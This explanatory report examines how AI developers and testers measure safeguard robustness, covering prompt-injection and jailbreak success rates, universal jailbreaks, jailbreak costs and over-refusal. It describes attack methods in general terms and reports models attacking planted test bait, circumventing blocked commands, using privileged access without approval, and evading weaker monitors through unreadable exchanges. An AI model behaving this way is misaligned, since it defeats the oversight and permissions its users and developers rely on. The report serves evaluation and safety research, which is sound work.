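# Measuring progress in reducing AI risk when zero risk is out of reach

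## Why do organisations report lower risk instead of zero risk?

AI developers test their systems for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards, and publish many of the results as numbers. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and nonprofits such as FAR.AI run their own external tests. The headline numbers are mostly comparisons. A company reports that its new model fails less often than the last one, or takes an attacker longer to break, but does not report that the risk has gone.

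OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a typical example. It reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, against 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, worked with OpenAI on the test and took 1,810 attacks from its own arena. Each attack hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, to get the agent to do harmful things such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments.

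OpenAI claims that on these attacks, with fifteen tries allowed, Astra with its safeguards on gave way about a third as often as Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't show how often real attackers will succeed, since they choose their own attacks and can keep trying after the fifteenth attempt. Nor can a comparison with Sol establish whether one failure in twelve is tolerable in an agent with access to somebody's bank account.

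### The vocabulary

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an agent that can spend its user's money. Risk combines the chance of the harm with its severity. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers, monitoring it, or limiting who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. The 8.5% is evidence about Astra's residual risk but doesn't measure it, because the figure leaves out severity and a leaked file counts the same as an emptied account.

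OpenAI uses its previous model as the baseline, so a fall in a risk measure is relative progress. Marginal risk is measured against what people could do without the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts who used frontier models (the most capable ones at the time) to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A new model can be safer than its predecessor and still add a good deal to what people could do with the internet alone.

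Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Prompt injection, the kind of attack Gray Swan used, hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material that an agent reads. The user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection. Developers report the results of such tests in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

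### Why nobody can show zero

Testers cannot try every input a language model might receive. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 already allow 10^100 different inputs. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Testers can still rely on samples, because most of those strings are gibberish and a well-trained model handles similar requests in similar ways. But they cannot prove that a model meets its specification on every input, as engineers can for some conventional software. Such a proof requires a specification, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, note that it remains difficult to specify desired behaviour precisely enough for models to exhibit it reliably across the range of real uses.

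Sampling can find failures but cannot establish that there are none, as Astra's results show. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking puzzles and planted a second copy of the answer in a surrounding part of the test machinery that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this bait in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's caveats, and it now warns that a zero rate on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. When OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, the model still overreached at times, for instance by using privileged access without clear approval.

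The same card has a clearer example from simulated office work, where Astra caused a service disruption in 0.0% of runs. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model to seek the user's approval before consequential actions, the figure rose to 0.3%. The true rate was probably above zero all along, and the first batch of runs happened not to include a failure. That is more likely than the policy making the model more disruptive. Running more trials makes it possible to detect rarer failures.

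Attackers also adapt, unlike physical hazards such as metal fatigue. Developers train models to resist known attacks, and attackers then invent new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced contest that produced over 60,000 successful prompt injections. They also report that success rates had fallen slightly over time, though attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time in 2025. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, describes attackers and defenders as evolving together.

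Developers usually respond with defence in depth, stacking several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together let through one in a thousand if their misses were independent. But attackers look for attacks that every layer will miss, and even one in a thousand is far from zero for a service that handles millions of requests.

Only a system that refuses everything would be sure to pose zero risk, and nobody would use it. Bengio and colleagues describe a less extreme trade-off between safety and usefulness, in which strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work but also helps people who want to break into computers. UK AI Security Institute staff suggest that this trade-off partly explains why some safeguards hold better than others, since misuse that resembles few legitimate requests is easier to block without annoying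 honest users. OpenAI therefore reports refusals of harmless requests alongside its safety scores, and says that Astra improved on both.

Even if one company's models refused every harmful request, the world's risk would not fall to zero, because attackers could use another company's model. For example, FAR.AI found that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain tested.

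### Does every system still have a universal jailbreak?

The strongest evidence that zero risk is out of reach in practice comes from AISI. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The same report also records progress, in that such attacks now take more work.

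The finding still held a year later, in the spring and summer of 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied that spring. Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's summer launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to turn up similar ones.

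FAR.AI reported in July 2026 that its testers had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They estimated that an attacker using their method would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. This is compatible with AISI's success against GPT-5.6, because the two organisations tested different kinds of attack. FAR.AI ran a broad, low-effort search with an automated toolkit that recombines known techniques, whereas AISI used experts who devise new attacks. FAR.AI also writes that its result is "not a certificate of safety", and it withheld some of its attacks.

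The evidence for the models of late 2026 is less direct. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan results in which prompt injection compromised even the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the worst, an open model from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time. Newer models are not always more resistant. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, in which the company acknowledges regressions in jailbreak resistance that led it to adjust what the models refuse. This evidence does not test AISI's claim on the newest systems, but it gives no reason to think that the claim no longer holds.

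### How older fields decide what is safe enough

Mines and railways cannot reach zero risk either, and the people who regulate them have had longer to think about it.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which arose when a mine roadway gave way and killed a miner. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much, and the Court of Appeal found against it. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", and that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to avert it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

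French railways use a different rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good". The total risk of a new transport system must be no higher than that of the comparable system already in service. Because the rule applies to overall risk, designers can accept more risk in one place if they remove at least as much in another. The cost of reducing risk further does not affect whether a system meets the rule.

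The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose that an inexpensive fix would cut Astra's rate from 8.5% to 4%. The British rule would require OpenAI to make the fix, but the French rule would not, since 8.5% is already well below Sol's 27%. If Astra's rate had instead been 30% and every remedy ruinously expensive, the British cost test would allow that rate and the French rule would not. To guard against such cases, Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable whatever the cost of lowering it.

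Claims of relative progress in AI resemble the French rule, but they lack the conditions it depends on. GAMAB works because the old railway has a long accident record and the public has come to accept it. GPT-5.6 Sol was only a few months old when it became Astra's baseline, and nobody had ruled its risks acceptable. GAMAB also compares total risk, while an attack success rate measures only one part of it. Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at its "Critical" level of cyber ability, so better resistance to attack does not by itself show that Astra as a whole is at least as safe as Sol.

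The closest equivalent to the British question of what is practicable is FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a frontier model should withstand, built entirely from defences that developers already run. It is hard for a developer to argue that a defence is impracticable when a competitor already uses it. But the standard is voluntary, and FAR.AI describes it as a floor. British law on AI has yet to define the harms and the acceptable risks, a need that comes first in the list of ten regulatory gaps in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

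The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the main American guidance, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot prevent every failure and have limited resources. It asks them to document residual risk, which it defines as the risk that remains after treatment, for the buyers and users of a system. This also makes the provider consider those risks before release. The framework lets organisations decide how much risk is tolerable, but where risk is unacceptable, for instance because there is a prospect of catastrophic harm, it calls for development and deployment to stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

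### Five links between a model and a harm

Applying any of these rules requires knowing the total risk, which no existing metric measures. Harm from an AI system usually depends on five factors: whether the model has a dangerous ability, whether the model's own tendency to misbehave or a user's intent turns that ability towards harm, whether the safeguards fail, how many people use the system, and how severe the damage is. Expected harm is roughly the product of these factors. Each published figure measures one of them, or at most part of two.

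| Link | What a metric can observe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Whether the model can do the harmful thing | Success on simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025 (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Tendency to misbehave | How often it oversteps without anyone asking it to | Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 5% of runs, Astra in none (OpenAI) |
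| Safeguard failure | How often, or how easily, protections give way | Experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and over 7 hours for another released six months later (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Amount of use | How many occasions for harm arise | Over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Severity of harm | How bad the outcome is | In simulated coding work Astra drew about 53% fewer flags than Sol at severity 3 or above (OpenAI) |

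Severity is the hardest of the five to observe before something goes wrong. OpenAI's grades describe what a model did in a simulation, where nobody suffered a loss. AISI gives a similar warning about its jailbreak times, because a model that complies with a dangerous request may give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

The formula is also too simple because its links affect each other. AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and it notes that greater capability can weaken a safeguard. For example, if an attacker and a strong model converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read, the monitor misses the whole exchange.

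## How does a red-team exercise become a rate that can be tracked?

Developers usually measure how often safeguards fail with an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as reached within a stated number of attempts and under stated conditions. The 8.5% that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra is one example. To calculate it, testers first had to decide what counted as harm, who would attack, how many attempts the attackers would get and which version of the system they would face. These decisions can change the rate more than a new generation of model does.

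### From a list of harms to a percentage

Testers start by listing goals. In a jailbreak test, a goal is a harmful request that the model should refuse. OpenAI's requests in testing Astra concerned biological, violent and cyber risks. In a prompt-injection test, a goal is an action that the agent should not take, such as sending a private file to a stranger. The list limits what the result can cover, so a rate built from attempts to steal data is little evidence of whether the model would help somebody grow a virus.

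The testers then choose attackers and give them a budget. Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one on prompt injection. Their co-authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, so the companies whose models are attacked also help to study the attacks. Attackers can also be programs. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models. OpenAI built it because existing red-teaming methods did not scale, and because its latest models scored so near the maximum on common robustness tests that the tests no longer separated them. A budget can be a number of hours or dollars, but for an attack success rate it is normally a number of attempts.

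An attack success rate depends at least as much on the system's configuration as on the attacker. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 prompt-injection attempts worked. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

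OpenAI also used different configurations for Astra's two main robustness tests. It ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) that protect the finished product, so those results probably overstate how easily an ordinary user could succeed. For the Gray Swan test, it used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. OpenAI does not specify in its account of the test whether Sol had equivalent safeguards. If Sol did not, some of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% comes from added protections, which still benefit users, rather than from a more robust model.

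After the attempts end, a judge decides which ones worked. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, the judge marks an answer down if it could meaningfully help someone carry out the harm, so a model that complies but gives useless advice loses little. Another laboratory might count any compliance as a failure. Judges also make mistakes, which becomes a serious problem when people compare rates from different tests.

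The last step is to combine the outcomes into a rate, and the percentage can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted per attempt or per goal. Suppose testers try to reach each of 100 goals 15 times, and 30 of the 1,500 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 2%. The share of goals reached within 15 tries is 30% if each success was on a different goal, but only 2% if the testers reached two goals on every try and never reached the others. Astra's 8.5% is a rate per goal, averaged across the harmful behaviours.

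### Fixed attacks and attackers who react

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, so testers can compare an old model and a new one directly and repeat the comparison easily. But the test favors the new model, because nobody has yet collected the attacks that work best on it. OpenAI built its static jailbreak set by telling attacker models, including GPT-Red, to get past earlier GPT models. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, and OpenAI acknowledges that this was to be expected from prompts designed to break earlier models.

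As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not do well on them merely by having trained on similar prompts. This supports the claim that the training taught the model something general. Astra still had an advantage as the newer model, because this attacker was also targeting older models.

In OpenAI's adaptive test, automated attackers probe the model, read its answers and change their approach over several turns of conversation. OpenAI scores the worst case, so when attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. A larger *n* can therefore lower the pass rate but not raise it. OpenAI reports that Astra also improved on earlier models in this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training, and calls Astra its most robust frontier model to date on both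 kinds of test.

A test can be multi-turn without being adaptive, or the reverse, although OpenAI's test is both. A script of ten prepared messages is multi-turn but not adaptive. An attacker who sends only single messages is still adaptive if they rewrite each one after a refusal. A model's results can also change on one measure but not on another. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

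The Gray Swan benchmark behind Astra's 8.5% is a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from competitions held no later than April 2026, and Astra came out in September. The figure therefore measures how well old attacks work on a new model, while a determined attacker would also try new ones.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 give some idea of how much adaptive attacks raise the success rate. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a success rate of 0.5% per attempt for that model on the Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic used an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Even with safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often as on the static benchmark, but the two tests used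 different environments, so adaptation can't explain the whole gap.

### What more attempts do to the rate

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p* and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

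The formula can also be used to calculate *p* from the rate over several attempts. Sol's 27.0% within 15 attempts implies a *p* of about 2.1% per attempt, and Astra's 8.5% implies about 0.6%. These values can then be used to calculate the rate for any other number of attempts.

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 15 (the published results) | 27.0% | 8.5% |
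| 100 | 88% | 45% |
| 500 | about 100% | 95% |

Sol is about three and a half times as likely as Astra to fail on a single attempt, but over 500 attempts the two models are almost equally likely to fail at least once. An attacker would need about 53 attempts on Astra to reach the 27% chance of success that 15 attempts give on Sol. This improvement is valuable if the attacker must pay for each attempt or risks discovery, but much less so if a program can make the attempts overnight.

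The formula is an idealisation, and the figures for 100 and 500 attempts are illustrations rather than forecasts. The assumption of equal odds is the first to fail, because some goals are much easier to reach than others. Attackers reach the easy goals in the first few attempts and are left with the hard ones, so the rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an example. In Gray Swan's test of that model, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but Gray Swan found 33.6% and 63%.

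For Astra, the opposite extreme would be that attacks always succeed on 8.5% of the goals and never on the rest. The rate would then be 8.5% after both 15 and 500 attempts. If each goal has its own fixed odds, the published result is compatible with any rate from 8.5% to 95% at 500 attempts. OpenAI could narrow that range by publishing the rate for more attempts, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

Real attempts are also not independent of each other. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the odds that later attempts succeed. The developer can learn from earlier attempts too. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so someone who makes 500 suspicious requests from one account may face a stricter model by the end. Testers who send each attempt to a fresh copy of the model miss both effects.

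A success rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the number of attempts. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 update reported that attackers succeeded about half the time with ten attempts, which corresponds to about 6.7% per attempt under the formula. Astra's per-attempt figure is 0.6%, but the update and OpenAI drew on different attacks and systems, so the ratio between the two figures doesn't measure a year's progress.

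### Points gained or failures removed

OpenAI also tests prompt injection in-house, with attacks generated by GPT-Red. For these tests it reports the defender's success rate, the share of attacks that the model withstands. On indirect attacks, the kind in Gray Swan's benchmark, this rate rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks, or about one in 27, and Astra on 0.21%, or about one in 480. The failure rate fell by about 94%, while the success rate rose by only 3.6 percentage points. Failures are the better thing to count when estimating harm, because each one is an occasion for damage. But a large relative fall can also make a developer's progress look greater than it is. A cut from two failures in a million to one is a fall of 50%, and hardly anybody would notice it.

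TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that both percentages measure successful attempts across OpenAI's test environments, and that the probability of a breach in real use also depends on how often anyone attacks and what the agent can reach. So neither percentage is the chance that a customer's agent will suffer an attack.

Another reason to be careful with the 94% is that OpenAI trains its models against an automated red-teaming agent and then measures them with the same family of attacks. Between Sol and Astra, failures on this internal test fell by a factor of about 18. On the attacks that Gray Swan had collected from outsiders, the implied rate per attempt fell by a factor of only about 3.5. Some of the larger gain may come from training against similar attacks. The improvement on the outside attacks is still substantial, and it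 is a better guide to how Astra would handle attacks from people outside OpenAI.

The two tests also rank the three GPT-5.6 variants differently, so a customer looking for the safest one would choose differently depending on the test. Sol, the most capable variant, did worst on OpenAI's indirect attacks, with a failure rate of 3.77% against 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was more robust than the other variants, according to the passage that Schneier quotes.

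A test stops being useful for tracking once models score close to the maximum. Astra withstands 99.99% of the direct attacks in OpenAI's internal test, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the developer or of OpenAI itself. Sol's failure rate on such attacks was already about 0.05%, according to TechRepublic, which left almost no room for improvement. OpenAI has also retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them. Retiring them is sensible, but each retirement ends a series of comparable results, so the next model's progress has to be measured from a new baseline.

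### Prompt-injection rates from one model to the next

Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest thing to a common measure, since OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on it and Gray Swan's public tracker covers Google DeepMind's models. The following table shows the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attempts succeeds.

| Model | Developer | Rate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | Anthropic's Opus 5 results, July 2026 (Schneier) |
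| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | the same |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | the same |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | the same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | the same |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | the same |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | the same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% | Astra's system card, September 2026 (OpenAI) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% | the same |
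| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 (iAfrica) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 2.3% | the same |

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it had the lowest rate yet seen on the benchmark, and Anthropic's Opus 5 beat it soon afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's Astra then cut the rate by more than two thirds. Google DeepMind's two Gemini 4 models led Gray Swan's tracker in December, with Anthropic's models close behind.

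Sol appears twice in the table, at 20.0% and at 27.0%. The attacks, the settings or the version of Sol must have differed between the two tests, and OpenAI says its set mixes attacks from two rounds of competition. Readers should therefore compare models only within one publication. Astra's 8.5% is about four times Opus 5's 2.0%, but the two figures come from different versions of the test. If OpenAI's version was harder for every model by the same ratio as for Sol, Astra would have scored about 6% on Anthropic's version. Opus 5 would then be ahead by a factor of three, though nobody has shown that the ratio carries over from Sol to Astra.

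Anthropic's best result comes from web browsing. For Opus 4.8, it had professional red-teamers attack the model in 129 web environments kept out of training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the newer model's browser agent had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. "Solved" is too strong, because the result covers only the attackers and scenarios Anthropic chose, and OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Still, the results from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 strongly suggest real progress.

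Refusal of harmful requests has not improved in the same way. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in extended conversations, though its answers about reducing the harm of risky behaviour were sometimes longer and more detailed than was desirable. Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse on single harmful messages. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes "some noticeable slippage" on Anthropic's measures of harmlessness for the newest pair of models, released in November 2026. He isn't worried, since most of the rates remain very high and he suspects that the model is often right and the scoring rubric wrong. He may be right, but a developer can blame the rubric for any bad result, and the argument would be more convincing if somebody had rescored the disputed answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 also became somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks. Better resistance to prompt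 injection is therefore no evidence that a model has become harder to persuade to help with something harmful.

### Why refusals of harmless requests belong beside the attack rate

A model could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, so the rate is informative only if the developer also reports over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

OpenAI's chart for Astra plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Astra does better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both, which OpenAI calls a Pareto improvement. OpenAI also found that Astra adds fewer needless or judgmental caveats. The chart is good evidence that Astra's higher safety score did not come from blanket caution. It doesn't show how often either kind of error occurs in everyday use, because OpenAI builds its benchmarks of harmful requests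 from difficult cases that its existing models were handling badly.

Other models have shown the trade-off that Astra avoided. In cyber-related tests of Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It is therefore unclear how much Sonnet 5 had improved at telling the two apart and how much it had simply become more likely to refuse. Tests that covered only malicious requests would have made the change look like plain progress.

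Over-refusal rates are often tiny, and small differences between them can be noise. When Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 in 2025, the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 97.27% to 98.76%, which cut failures by more than half. Over-refusal rose from 0.05% to 0.08%, with margins of error of 0.07 and 0.09 points, so that increase could easily be chance. Even so, a small rate matters when nearly all requests are harmless. At 0.08%, a service that received a million harmless requests a day would refuse 800 of them.

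Over-refusal can also come from the filters around a model. Claude Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with a larger drop for cybersecurity (60%) than for biology (40%). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the company has removed many false alarms without reducing safety. But blocks would also fall if the filters had begun to miss real attacks. Telling the two apart requires an attack success rate for both sets of filters, measured with the same attacks.

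Independent evaluators have begun to score the two errors together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A single score makes models easy to rank, and developers can no longer raise a model's rank by making it refuse everything. But an overcautious model and a permissive one can get the same score, so a buyer still needs to see the separate rates.

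## How much effort does it take to break a safeguard?

An attack success rate is measured over a fixed number of attempts. To measure effort, testers instead keep attacking until something works and record what it took. AISI had broken every system it had tested, so it could distinguish them by the effort required but not by whether they passed or failed.

Testers record the effort needed to break a safeguard in hours of skilled work or in money. Companies also run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. An unclaimed prize is some evidence that a successful attack takes more work than the prize is worth.

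### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak for each system that would get it to answer requests about biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well.

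On the first system, the expert only had to find and apply an already public vulnerability, while the second required a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore don't include the time somebody else spent inventing the public attack. The gain is still real, because a malicious expert would have faced the same difference.

The gain also comes from comparing only two systems. The institute doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether one company improved or two companies differed. Luck also affects the search times, since an expert may find a working idea in the first hour or the tenth. If the chance of success were the same in every minute of work, one search on each system would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600 (a 95% interval). That assumption is crude, particularly for the system broken with a known attack, but the wide interval suggests that one search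 per system gives only a very rough estimate of the gain.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. The testers were specialists, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one. The measured time also ends when the model complies, whether or not any harm would follow.

Other comparisons by the same team show that progress was uneven. Davies described a model whose safeguards took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. Among the latest models from different companies, some took his team about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours.

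Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk. Users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies it doesn't host. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that progress can look rapid or very limited depending on which systems and subjects people measure.

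AISI's 2026 findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 concern cyber misuse, so they neither extend the 40-fold comparison nor show a decline from it.

### The price of a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI measures effort in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), its testers combined known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. They tried each attack on eight harmful requests in a subject and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. Only attacks that survived a second round were tested on the full set of 72 requests to determine whether they counted as universal.

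The team calculated the headline figures by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It also estimated the expected cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. For this, it multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attacks to try and the number of attempts per attack, discounting attacks that are near-copies of each other.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
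|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Average spend per jailbreak found at random | $58 | $278 | none found |
| Expected cost of the first jailbreak (median of five subjects) | $164 | $393 | above about $14,200 |
| The same, without dropping weak attacks early | $925 | about $3,300 | above about $14,200 |

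FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 for each of the two stronger models is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak, not the amount it spent searching. If 1,000 randomly drawn attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. An attacker should then expect to try at least 333 before one succeeds, and FAR.AI converts this kind of limit into dollars. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no such jailbreak to find. A longer search that also found nothing would raise the bound even if the models had not changed.

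Because of this, there is no exact ratio between the strongest and weakest models. Applying the same calculation to both, for chemistry alone, gives a gap of at least 139-fold. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives about 245, but those two figures come from different calculations. FAR.AI's own claim of more than a hundredfold is about as much as the data support. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol share the same bound, so the bound can't be used to rank them.

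The $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as enough for an attack that worked in every subject, and gives $24 for cyber misuse alone. But the full results show no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 on biology, even among the expert-built attacks.

It also covers only model access for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, not wages or the cost of building the tools. Skill lowers the cost, since 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The automated judges missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed, so the real prices for the weaker models may be lower. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed considerably but the ranking stayed the same. A separate August ranking by the security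 company F5 (2026) also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

The leaderboard has so far been less useful for measuring progress over time. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks on biology fell from 10 to 0, but the numbers in the other four subjects stayed similar or rose. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had already withstood every attack, so their successors could not improve on their results.

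### Constitutional Classifiers, before and after

Anthropic has published figures on how much effort it takes to break two generations of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these filters on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme that tested a prototype. The programme invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions.

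The team estimated the hours from usage logs by counting the blocks of time in which each participant was active, then calibrated the total against paid surveys. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and it may be too high because people can overstate their hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. Bounty payments can be much lower than the cost of the same work at professional rates.

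One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment error that let the model keep writing briefly after a classifier had flagged the answer, and they did not count it against the classifiers. Excluding it is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but a real attacker could have used the error.

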